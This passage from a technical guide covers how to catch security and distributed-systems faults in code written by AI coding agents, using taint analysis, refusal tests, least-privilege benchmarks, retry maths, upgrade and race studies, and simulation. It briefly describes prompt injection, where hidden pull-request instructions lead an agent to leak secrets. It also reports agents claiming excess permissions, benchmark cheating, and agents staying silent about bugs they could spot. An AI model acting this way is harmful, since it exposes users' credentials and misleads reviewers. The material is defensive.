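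When an agent has read-only credentials, the service it connects to rejects its writes. For example, if the agent's database account lacks permission to delete tables, the database rejects `DROP TABLE` whatever the agent's reason for sending it. For the team with the scratch tables, Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default. They would grant wider permission briefly when a task needs it, and require separate approval before any change to the tables' structure. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read customers' addresses can still copy them into a log or a message.

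For cloud resources such as servers and databases, a preview shows the writes before they happen. Tools such as Terraform compare a written description of the desired resources with those that exist, and list what they would create, change or destroy, for a person or a program to approve. A preview would have shown the developer on Azure an enterprise-grade database before the first bill. The preview covers only changes made through the tool, so the agent must not hold credentials that let it create resources directly. The resources may also change between the preview and the approval, so the tool should apply exactly the plan the reviewer saw, or stop.

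Preview options can be faulty. *ETAS* cites a user of aider, another coding agent, who wanted a patch to review. The option to show the differences modified the files, and adding the dry-run option, which is supposed to prevent changes, produced no patch. A developer can try a preview in a test account first and check that nothing there changed.

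## How can a change that crosses a trust boundary be found?

To find a fault like the account fault in the order export, a developer has to trace where each value comes from and who is allowed to act on it. Comparing effect sets wouldn't reveal this fault, because both versions create orders at the warehouse. They differ only in that the web endpoint takes the account number from the customer's request.

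### Drawing the boundaries

A *data-flow diagram* shows how information moves through a system. It contains the people and outside systems that exchange data with the program, the parts of the program that process the data, the places that store it, and an arrow for each flow. A developer can add the trust boundaries in four steps:

1. Write next to each element who controls it. The customer controls the browser, the shop controls its server and database, and the warehouse company controls its API.
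2. Draw a dashed line across every arrow that connects elements with different owners or different authority.
3. At each crossing, list the values that cross and ask who could have altered them.
4. Note which check each value needs and where that check runs. A check in the browser doesn't count, because the customer can bypass it.

After the agent's patch, the diagram for the order export looks like this:

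```
order database                      customer's browser
      |                                     |
      | account: verified                   | account: customer can change it
      |                            - - - - -|- - - - -   trust boundary
      v                                     v
nightly_export                          web_send <--- session (account: verified)
      |                                     |
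      +---------> send_order <------(*)-----+
                       |
             - - - - - | - - - - -   trust boundary
                       v
                 warehouse API
```

Before the patch, only the left branch existed. At the point marked (*), `account_id` changes from a verified value to one the caller controls. The session holds a verified account number, but `web_send` doesn't use it.

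A reviewer can compare the diagrams from before and after a change and ask for an explanation of every new arrow that crosses a trust boundary. The comparison works only if somebody keeps the diagram up to date.

### Why ordinary tests pass

Most tests call the code the way an honest customer would. A permission check has no effect on a caller who has permission, so these tests give the same result with or without the check. Adding a second customer to the shop's test data wouldn't help if each customer still sent their own account number.

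Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which three coding agents each built a family web app and a multiplayer racing game. In both apps, all three agents left sensitive operations open to callers who hadn't logged in. In the game, they wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but didn't connect it to the WebSocket, a second channel that stays open between browser and server. The server also accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them, and an honest player wouldn't notice any of these flaws.

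DryRun Security, which ran the experiment, sells code review and used its own product to find the faults. It did not have human developers build the same apps for comparison, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. But the WebSocket fault closely resembles the one in the order export. In both, a check protects one entry point, and the agent adds another without it.

### The confused deputy

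A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the operators' billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

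In the order export, the shop's server is the deputy, and its credentials let it create warehouse orders for any account. If a customer supplies somebody else's account number, the server uses them to create the order. The warehouse can't detect the problem, because the request does come from the shop. One remedy is for `send_order` to accept proof of the caller's authority, such as the session or the `VerifiedAccount` type, instead of a bare number.

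A coding agent can also become a confused deputy. Some teams run an agent automatically on every pull request and give it access to the organisation's passwords and keys. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that an outsider can hide instructions in a pull request and get the agent to reveal those secrets. It recommends giving such agents only the permissions their job requires.

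### Tracing an untrusted value to the warehouse

*Taint analysis* searches the code for paths by which untrusted data can reach a sensitive operation without passing a required check. It needs three lists:

- *sources*, where untrusted values enter, such as the fields of a browser request
- *sinks*, operations that must not receive such values, such as `warehouse.create`
- *sanitisers*, checks that make a value acceptable to a particular sink

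Suppose the agent wrote this endpoint:

```python
def web_send(request, session):
    order = find_own_order(session.account_id, request.order_id)
    return send_order(order, request.account_id)
```

The function `find_own_order` returns an order only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. The analyser then works through the code:

1. It marks `request.order_id` and `request.account_id` as tainted, because both come from the browser.
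2. The order number goes into `find_own_order`, which is on the list of sanitisers, so the analyser treats the resulting order as clean.
3. The account number goes straight into `send_order`, so the parameter `account_id` is now tainted.
4. Inside `send_order`, the parameter reaches `warehouse.create`, which is a sink. The analyser reports the whole path from the request to the warehouse.

It reports nothing for the call from `nightly_export` because that account number comes from the shop's database. If a developer replaces `request.account_id` with `session.account_id`, the warning disappears.

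The result depends on the lists, and two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, rely on ready-made ones for popular libraries (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025). These typically cover database queries and system commands, but they can't include the shop's own warehouse client. Until somebody adds `warehouse.create` as a sink, the analyser has no basis for reporting this path.

Wrongly listing a function as a sanitiser can also hide the fault. A function that checks whether an account number has eight digits doesn't establish who owns the account, so it shouldn't be listed here. Storing a value can hide the fault too. If `web_send` saved a failed order with the customer's false account number, `replay_failed` would later read that number from the shop's own database, and the analyser would treat it as clean. Like any static analysis, taint analysis can also fail to follow a value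 through an indirect call.

### Noninterference

Taint analysis searches for particular paths. *Noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is the stronger requirement that one user's actions or data have no effect at all on what another user can observe. Suppose Anna and Ben are customers. For any two states s₁ and s₂ of the system, including requests that are waiting,

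s₁ ≈ s₂ ⇒ P(s₁) ≈ P(s₂)

Here P(s) is the state after program P has run, and ≈ means "looks the same to Ben". If Ben can't tell two states apart before P runs, he must not be able to tell them apart after it runs.

The faulty endpoint violates this formula. In s₁, Anna's waiting request contains her own account number, and in s₂ it contains Ben's. Ben's view of the shop is the same in both. After the program runs, Ben's account has a new order if it started from s₂, but not if it started from s₁. A developer can test for this by running the program on both requests and comparing everything Ben can see.

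No real shop satisfies the formula completely. If Anna buys the last kettle, Ben sees that it has sold out. A login page has to tell visitors whether their password was right, which reveals a little about the correct password. Developers therefore have to define exceptions. A deliberate release of protected information is called *declassification*.

Code that treats a special case differently can leak information. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django, a web framework. When an account had no usable password, the agent's code returned immediately instead of doing the usual slow calculation. The answer was correct, but an attacker could work out which usernames existed by measuring the response time. The secure version does a dummy calculation so that both cases take about the same time.

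### Tests that the system must refuse

A permission table is more practical than a general formula. It lists each role and the actions it may take on each resource. For the web endpoint, it might look like this:

| Role | Send own order | Send another customer's order | Send an order under the wrong account | Start the full nightly export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor without a login | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
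| Customer | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Support employee | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

Tests with honest callers cover at most the three "Allow" cells. Each of the nine "Refuse" cells needs its own test, in which somebody attempts the forbidden action. The following test covers the fault in the agent's patch, using a fake warehouse that records orders:

```python
def test_customer_cannot_use_another_account():
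    request = Request(order_id=ANNAS_ORDER, account_id=BENS_ACCOUNT)
    web_send(request, session=ANNAS_SESSION)
    assert warehouse.orders_for(BENS_ACCOUNT) == []
```

The test checks the warehouse's records rather than the error message, because an endpoint could create the order and then return an error. The test also passes if the endpoint ignores the account number in the request and uses the session's. A completely broken endpoint would pass too, so the developer should add a second test in which Anna's normal request succeeds. To confirm that the first test can fail, the developer can delete the permission check and rerun the test.

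A script can catch forgotten endpoints by listing every endpoint in the program and failing the build if one is missing from the table. A script that also covered WebSockets would have flagged the open channel in the racing games. OWASP recommends writing authorisation tests by hand and adding hostile cases that the agent didn't generate, such as expired logins.

### Choosing permissions for the agent

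The permission table also needs a row for the agent. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* presents AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks that tests whether a model can write that row. Given a task and its environment, the model decides which files an agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the reference answers, and programs check whether an agent can still finish the task and whether an attack succeeds.

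Models often take more authority than they need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that tests on the FORTIS benchmark showed substantial excess authority in ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Sometimes no single smallest set of permissions exists. Suppose an agent could investigate missing orders with access to either the order database or the complete server logs, neither of which includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, calendars and files, but for only 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Risk levels don't always settle the choice, since Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355. Someone has to decide which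 data would do more harm if the agent misused it.

### Forbidding calls between modules

A team can also prevent the shortcut that the agent took. ArchUnit for Java and Import Linter for Python check which parts of a program use which others, and they can fail the build if a change breaks a rule. The shop could set these rules for direct imports:

```
web               may import      customer_orders
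web               may not import  export, warehouse_client
customer_orders   may import      export
```

The agent's patch would fail because `web_send` uses `send_order` from the `export` module. The agent would have to use `customer_orders` instead, whose functions take the session and don't let the caller supply an account number.

A person should approve every change to the rules file, as with the stored list of capabilities. The agent could also get around the rules by copying the sending code into the `web` module, and only a reviewer or a test would find the copy.

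### How often working code is insecure

Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents leave such holes in real projects. They started from security fixes in open-source Python projects and built 186 tasks:

1. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature.
2. They had an agent write a request for that feature without mentioning security.
3. They tested each solution with the project's functional tests and with security tests for the vulnerability that people had originally introduced.

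The best agent in late 2025, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, produced a working solution for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools, extended the benchmark to 200 tasks and has tested newer models. The scores below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* for the three older models and from Compagna (2026) for the others. The third column is the first minus the second.

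| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |

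In Claude Code, the share of working solutions that were also secure rose from 13% with Sonnet 4 to 42% with Fable 5.1. But the newer models also solve more tasks, so the last column hasn't fallen. A team that accepted every solution that passed the functional tests would still get an insecure feature in about half of these tasks.

Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that a still newer model matches Fable 5.1 on security. Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions because it had reproduced the project's real fix from its training data. If those solutions count as failures, that would explain the lower share of working code.

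Endor Labs estimates that each score is uncertain by two to three percentage points, so Fable 5.1's small lead over Astra means little. The company has also revised some scores after finding errors and cheating. An independent researcher, funded by another security company, found similar results for four models older than Opus 5 and Astra. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that 83% to 95% of these models' solutions worked, and 24% to 36% were also free of the flaw that each task tested for.

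These rates don't apply to everyday changes, because every task involves a feature that a person once got wrong, so the original developers' first versions would have scored 0% on security.

Sajadi and colleagues found far lower rates in more ordinary work. They had an older model, Llama 3.3, write patches for about 21,000 issues from SWE-bench, then ran three static analysers on the files before and after each patch. If at least two analysers reported new problems in the same file, a researcher inspected the findings. Llama's patches introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities (about six per 1,000 issues), while the developers' own patches for the same issues introduced 12.

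The developers' patches came from merged pull requests, whereas nobody had reviewed Llama's, so review may explain part of the difference. On the smaller test set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers two, which is too few to compare. OpenHands introduced 44 on the same set, but 35 were in its patches for three issues. The method also misses any fault that the analysers have no rule for, which probably includes most missing permission checks.

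### Agents copy faults from nearby code

One reason agents write insecure code is that they imitate code already in the repository. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* with 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to write it again. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure. They then ran the new code on an input known to trigger the error to check whether the agent had reintroduced it.

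All five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest in the study, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% secure solutions to 42%.

The researchers selected tasks that had close counterparts elsewhere in the repository, so the effect is probably smaller when there is less to copy. In a second experiment, three agents each built 96 web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The faults that spread most were poorly protected passwords, unsafe file paths and cross-site scripting, so the evidence that agents copy code that lacks permission checks is weaker.

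When the researchers later asked three of the models whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, the models correctly identified the fault in 69.9% of cases on average. When not asked, they rarely warned the user. Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases and Astra never did. Asking takes little effort, but, as in the Vagabond experiment, no false-alarm rate is available.

### Do better models and security prompts close the gap?

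Better models have clearly helped. In Compagna's figures, the score for solutions that both work and are secure rose 14 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, well beyond the uncertainty of the scores.

Security prompts helped less in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, where the standard instructions already included a general security reminder. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks. Asking the agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself raised that share to 14.5%, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

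Newer models seem to benefit more from security instructions. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, one sentence asking for good security practice raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were secure from 42% to 68% when the surrounding code was insecure. About a third were still vulnerable. Across all five models, either this sentence or a warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in that share between secure and insecure surrounding code to 11–32 percentage points. Telling agents to follow the repository's existing style, which a team might naturally do, widened the gap to 39–55 points.

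A security prompt is therefore worth including, but a team can't rely on it to make a patch secure. Prompts and better models are likely to help most with well-known weaknesses. Neither can supply a rule specific to the shop, such as whether a support employee may send a customer's order.

Someone still has to find out which patches are secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each, but that reading all the patches from the same run would cost about $7,800. Endor Labs, which published the estimate, sells tools for checking patches. The shop can run its nine refusal tests on every patch at almost no cost, whichever model wrote it, but the tests cover only the rules in the shop's table.

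## Which failures appear only when the parts run together?

Each of the shop's nine refusal tests sends one request to one copy of the program and waits for the answer. In production, twenty workers, a web endpoint and the warehouse's servers all run at once, and the shop installs new versions while they work. Four kinds of failure need conditions like these:

- *Overload from retries*: programs respond to a slow service by calling it more often.
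- *Mixed versions*: old and new copies of a program run side by side and exchange data that only one of them handles correctly.
- *Conflicting readings*: two services use the same data and attach different meanings to it.
- *Races*: concurrent processes act in an order that nobody planned for.

### How one order becomes 64 requests

The helper `send_order` makes up to four attempts. Suppose the shop's scheduler also starts a failed order up to four times, and the network library inside `warehouse.create` sends each request up to four times before it reports a timeout. While the warehouse is down, one order leads to four starts, 16 attempts by the helper and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

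A limit of four is modest in each place. A reviewer who reads the helper's diff sees only one of the three limits, because the scheduler's is in a configuration file and the library's is a default in third-party code.

Nobody notices the multiplication while the warehouse works. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, and the layers together allow *n* requests, the expected number of requests per order is (1 − *p*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *p*):

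| Chance that a request fails | Requests per order if one layer retries | Requests per order if three layers retry |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

A test against a healthy warehouse measures only the top row. Real failures also aren't independent. The more requests an overloaded warehouse receives, the more of them fail, so the extra requests push the shop further down the table. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calls a failure that grows through this kind of feedback a *cascading failure*. In its example, one copy of a service fails from overload, its share of the work moves to the remaining copies, and they fail too.

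The random wait of 15 to 45 seconds, which open-ended AI reviews often failed to suggest, keeps the workers from all calling again at the same moment, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls. Brooker (2022) makes this point about *backoff*, which means waiting between attempts, usually longer after each failure. Backoff helps with short spikes, but in a long overload it only postpones the work, and the calls still multiply as before.

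Brooker allows one exception, for a small number of clients that each finish one request before starting the next, because a delay then holds back their later requests too. The nightly workers fit this exception, since a worker waiting to resend order 1001 hasn't begun order 1002. But customers at the web endpoint keep sending orders no matter how long the server waits. If they send ten orders a second while the warehouse is down, and only the helper retries, the warehouse soon receives 40 requests a second, whether the wait is five seconds or thirty. If all three layers retry, the rate climbs towards 640. As with the account number, the helper's behaviour is acceptable in the nightly job but harmful at the web endpoint.

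A team can reduce the number of calls by letting only one layer retry and limiting that layer's total retries. The limit is often a *token bucket*. Each retry uses a token, each successful call adds a fraction of one, and the program stops retrying when the bucket is empty. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* compares this with a *circuit breaker*, which stops all calls once, say, more than 10% of them fail. A circuit breaker makes the system switch between two modes, which is hard to test, and it can slow recovery by cutting off a service that could still have handled some requests. With either method, the shop needs somewhere to keep the orders it didn't send.

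Overload can also cause more overload without retries. Qian, Tan and Zhang describe a case at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a program that managed a group of servers restarted some of them and moved their data to others. A bug put far too many rarely used pieces of data on a few servers. Their status reports became so long that they arrived late, so the program classified the servers as unhealthy and moved their data to other servers, which then sent long reports as well.

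A single test would need several unusual conditions at once to reproduce that loop. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) instead combines results from separate tests. It injects one fault into an existing test and records which other faults follow. If losing a server causes overcrowding in one test, and overcrowding causes the loss of a server in another, the tool joins the two into a possible loop. It reported 15 such failures in widely used open-source systems, and developers have confirmed five. The tool only estimates whether the conditions of two tests can occur together, so some of the other ten may be false alarms.

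### Old and new versions side by side

Large services rarely stop for an update. In a *rolling upgrade*, a team replaces the running copies one after another, so both versions are in use for a while.

The idempotency key that prevents duplicate orders can fail during such an upgrade. Suppose a worker running the shop's original export sends order 1001 without a key. The warehouse records the order, but the reply gets lost. The upgrade then replaces this worker. The new worker finds the order still marked unsent and sends it again with the key `export-1001`. The warehouse has never seen this key, so it creates a second order. Tests of either version alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

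Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, analysed 123 upgrade failures from eight open-source distributed systems. In 63% of the cases, two versions of the software were written with incompatible assumptions about the same data. That data was in stored files in 60% of these cases and in network messages in the other 40%. Returning to the old version may not undo the damage if the new version has already written files.

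A simple example comes from HDFS, a file system that spreads files over many machines. It recorded the type of each storage device as that type's position in a list. Developers added a new type in the middle of the list, which raised the number of every later type by one. Machines running the old and new versions then interpreted the same number differently, although each version was consistent with itself.

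Another third of the failures came from the upgrade interfering with ordinary work. In HDFS, for example, a program writing data waited 30 seconds for a server to restart. That was long enough for a normal restart but not for an upgrade, so the program marked the server as permanently bad, and new data could end up with too few copies.

Zhang and colleagues could date 112 of the upgrade failures, and 70 of those were reported after the faulty version's release. Yet more than 80% of all the upgrade failures can appear between two consecutive versions, and half can be triggered by running the project's existing stress tests across an upgrade with default settings. Their tool, which reuses existing tests this way, found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems.

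*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool described above can trigger only a third of the failures in the earlier study. The UpFuzz tool generates its own commands, favours those that produce unusual stored data in formats the new version has changed, and then performs the upgrade. It found 15 previously unknown format bugs in current versions of three storage systems. Four of the bugs corrupt or lose data, and developers have confirmed eight of the 15.

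Han and colleagues describe an older bug in Cassandra, a database, that shows how specific the trigger can be. After an upgrade, a query for one row returned two, but only if the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block and a user had dropped the table's last column.

The shop's own upgrade test can be short. It starts an old worker with a fake warehouse, discards the warehouse's reply, replaces the worker with a new one and counts the orders the warehouse received.

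### Services that read the same data differently

The later patch to the shop's helper made `send_order` return as soon as it had placed an order in a queue. Suppose the export then marks the order as `sent`. A refund program, written by another team, refuses refunds for `sent` orders because that team took `sent` to mean that the warehouse has the order. Both programs do what their developers intended, but a customer whose order never left the queue can't get a refund.

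Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied cases like this, in which every system involved is correct by its own specification. They read 55 incident reports from Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and attributed 11 of the incidents (20%) to such disagreements between systems. The reports gave few technical details, so the researchers had to use their judgement. Cloud companies also tend to publish only their worst incidents, so the 20% doesn't apply to incidents in general.

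In one of the 11, a monitor at Google that was no longer registered reported zero resource usage. A quota system treated the zero as the expected load of Google's user identification service and cut that service's resources. The resulting outage affected YouTube and Gmail.

Tang and colleagues then collected 120 detailed cases from seven open-source systems that companies often run together. In one, the data-processing program Spark read compressed files from HDFS. HDFS gives the size of a compressed file as −1, but Spark requires a size of at least zero, so the job failed. A mock of HDFS written by someone who assumed that file sizes are never negative would never have returned −1.

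Disagreements about data caused 51% of the cases, and disagreements about configuration or monitoring caused 32%. The rest concerned control, such as scheduling. In one of these, Flink, another data-processing program, requested computing resources from a resource manager called YARN and was built to receive them within half a second. YARN took longer when the request was large, so Flink repeated all its pending requests every half second, each time on top of the earlier ones, until it had requested more than 4,000 containers and overloaded YARN.

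A team has to run both real systems together to catch a disagreement before release. Tang and colleagues ran Spark with Hive, a system for querying stored tables, and found 15 new discrepancies, nine of which developers acknowledged. The shop would likewise have to test with the real refund program and at least a test account at the real warehouse.

### The race behind the DynamoDB outage

In a *race condition*, the result depends on which of several concurrent processes acts first. Suppose the function `replay_failed` and a nightly worker both look up order 1001. Both find it unsent, and both send it. Each check was correct when it ran, but the first send made the other process's check out of date.

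A check that went out of date also started the roughly 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the network addresses of machines.

A component called the Planner regularly writes plans that say which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, work independently to apply these plans to the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, shortly before midnight Pacific time, two Enactors (A and B here) collided:

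| Enactor A | Enactor B | DynamoDB's entry in the directory |
|---|---|---|
| Checks its plan, which is newer than the last one | | An earlier plan |
| Works slowly through other entries, with unusual delays | Applies a much newer plan to every entry | B's new plan |
| Applies its old plan without another check | Starts to delete outdated plans | A's old plan |
| | Deletes A's plan as outdated | Empty |

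New connections to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region then failed. Because B had deleted the plan in use, no Enactor could apply another one, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

A common remedy for this kind of race is to combine the check and the write in one indivisible step, which replaces the entry only if its current plan is older than the new one. AWS had already made the writes indivisible, so two Enactors couldn't leave a half-written entry, but each Enactor checked the plan's age earlier, in a separate step. Preventing the clean-up from deleting the plan in use would also have helped, because DynamoDB would have been left with old addresses instead of none. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it had fixed the race and added further protection.

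Engineers restored the directory in under three hours, but the disruption lasted until the following afternoon, partly because of overload. Another AWS program holds a *lease*, a claim that it must renew every few minutes, on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out before they finished. It then queued new attempts behind them. AWS had no prepared procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines to clear the queues. The leases were back about three hours after DynamoDB returned, but a backlog of network settings then caused further failures.

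AWS is building tests for this recovery process. It attributes the outage to a latent race condition in the automation, not to AI-written code, so the outage illustrates how these failures work but isn't evidence about coding agents.

### Most failures fit on three machines

The DynamoDB outage involved a huge system, but a test with two Enactors and a few plans could have reproduced the race. This seems to be typical. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, including HDFS and Cassandra, and found that 98% could occur with three machines or fewer. Zhang and colleagues later found that none of the upgrade failures they studied needed more than three.

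Yuan and colleagues also concluded that a unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures. They use the term broadly, since one of their examples starts three simulated machines and makes them lose contact. The projects' own tests had still missed these failures. Most of the failures (also 77%) needed more than one event, such as a file write followed by the start of a new machine, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered. So a small test is enough in most cases, but someone has to find the right events and their order.

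Error handling is a good place to look first. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, affecting all or most users. In 92% of these, the system detected a nonfatal error and then handled it badly. Some of the mistakes were trivial. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In 2%, the code had a note such as "TODO" in place of error handling, and one such omission took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

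One fix to HBase, a database, shows why the four kinds of failure are hard to treat separately. HBase lost data because its code only logged an error that occurred while it was splitting a large table, so the developers made the code retry.

Only seven of the 198 failures in the 2014 study were upgrade failures, but upgrade failures are more often severe. Zhang and colleagues classed 67% of the upgrade failures they studied as catastrophic, compared with 24% of the failures in the 2014 study. Both studies cover mature systems from before coding agents, so they can't show how often agents' changes fail in these ways. Their findings on error handling still matter for agents, because most of the new error-handling code in agents' pull requests is untested.

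### Working back from losses

A team can look for dangerous combinations before it runs any code. Leveson's method for this is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and it has four steps, applied here to the order export:

1. List the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. The shop could lose goods, a customer could lose control of an account, and the warehouse could stop accepting orders. A state in which the warehouse holds the same order twice could lead to the loss of goods.
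2. Draw the controllers, their commands and their feedback. The export commands the warehouse to create an order, and its only feedback is the reply.
3. Go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Look for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, and write a constraint that prevents it.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

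| Problem with "create this order" | Case in the export |
|---|---|
| The export doesn't give the command when it should | All four attempts fail, and nobody sends the order later |
| It gives the command when it shouldn't | The warehouse already has the order, or the account isn't the customer's |
| It gives the command at the wrong time | All workers repeat their calls together |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The export keeps calling throughout a long outage |

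For the duplicate order, the analyst would trace the unsafe command to the export's feedback, because a missing reply doesn't show whether the warehouse has the order. The resulting constraint is the unique key.

The people who run the business have to list the losses, because the code doesn't record which outcomes they consider unacceptable. If nobody lists "a stranger learns a customer's address" as a loss, the analysis gives no reason to examine the upload of failed orders to a storage service. STPA produces constraints but no evidence that the code meets them, so the shop still has to test each one.

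### Replaying thousands of schedules

*Deterministic simulation* searches for harmful sequences automatically. The real program runs inside a simulator that controls everything around it:

1. The simulator supplies the clock, the network and the disk. A 30-second pause takes almost no real time.
2. A random number generator decides which worker acts next, which message gets lost and which machine crashes. Its starting number is called a *seed*.
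3. During the run, the simulator checks the program's invariants.
4. If an invariant fails, the developer runs the same seed again and gets exactly the same sequence of events.

Ordinary tests of concurrent programs don't reliably reproduce failures. A race condition may appear once and then not recur for weeks, and Yuan and colleagues sometimes had to add artificial delays to reproduce one.

*Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, used the method. The company had coding agents build redis-rust, a version of the in-memory database Redis, and Helix, which stores and delivers streams of messages. The first version of redis-rust compiled and passed its tests within hours, but many details were subtly wrong. The developers then added more checks, each in response to something the earlier ones had missed.

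For Helix, people wrote down the main invariants before the agents wrote the code. One was that a reader must be able to receive every message the system has acknowledged. Each simulation took about five seconds. The developers first ran 500 seeds per component and later 10 million across all components.

The simulation exposed a fault in the code that saves incoming messages to disk. The program cleared its copy in memory before the disk had confirmed the write. When the simulator made the disk fail at that moment, the data were lost because the program had no copy left to retry the write. Keles and colleagues consider such a fault easy to miss in review.

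Rare faults can take many seeds to find. If one random schedule in 1,000 exposes a fault, 500 independent runs have only a 39% chance of finding it, while 10 million runs would almost certainly find it. If only one schedule in 10 million exposes the fault, even 10 million runs have a 63% chance of finding it.

Running more simulations won't reveal a failure if nobody has stated the property it violates. Datadog's redis-rust used eight times as much memory as Redis, partly because it reserved large blocks of memory at startup. The simulations couldn't reveal this because no invariant limited memory use. The developers noticed it when they ran both programs on the same traffic, and an agent then cut redis-rust's memory use by 87%.

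Someone also has to decide how the simulated external systems behave. If the shop's simulated warehouse could never record an order and then fail to reply, no seed would produce a duplicate order.

The results come from Datadog, which has an interest in showing that software written by agents needs monitoring. The article describes both systems in *staging*, a copy of the production environment used for trials, and gives no count of the faults the simulation missed. Keles and colleagues estimate that making the invariants explicit takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code. Their claim that automated checks could replace code review as the main source of correctness rests on two systems and on experienced developers, who also approved changes to the architecture.

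Other teams use simulation earlier, during design. AI Engineer (2026) reports on a talk by Tornow, whose team found that an agent could build a production system once people had written down the design decisions. For a later project, the team gave the agent a deterministic simulation so that it could work out the design before building anything.

### Checking every state

A simulation samples possible runs, while a *model checker* visits every state that a simplified description of the system, the *model*, can reach.

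Take one order, one worker and at most two attempts. Each attempt can end in three ways: the request gets lost, the warehouse records the order but the reply gets lost, or both arrive. A state consists of the number of attempts, the number of orders at the warehouse and whether the export has received a reply. The checker finds these states:

| Attempts | Orders at the warehouse | Reply received | Reachable without a key | Reachable with a key |
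|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The invariant "at most one order" fails in the last two rows. The checker also prints the steps that lead to the failure: the warehouse records the order, the reply gets lost, and the export sends the order again. With the key, no reachable state breaks the invariant.

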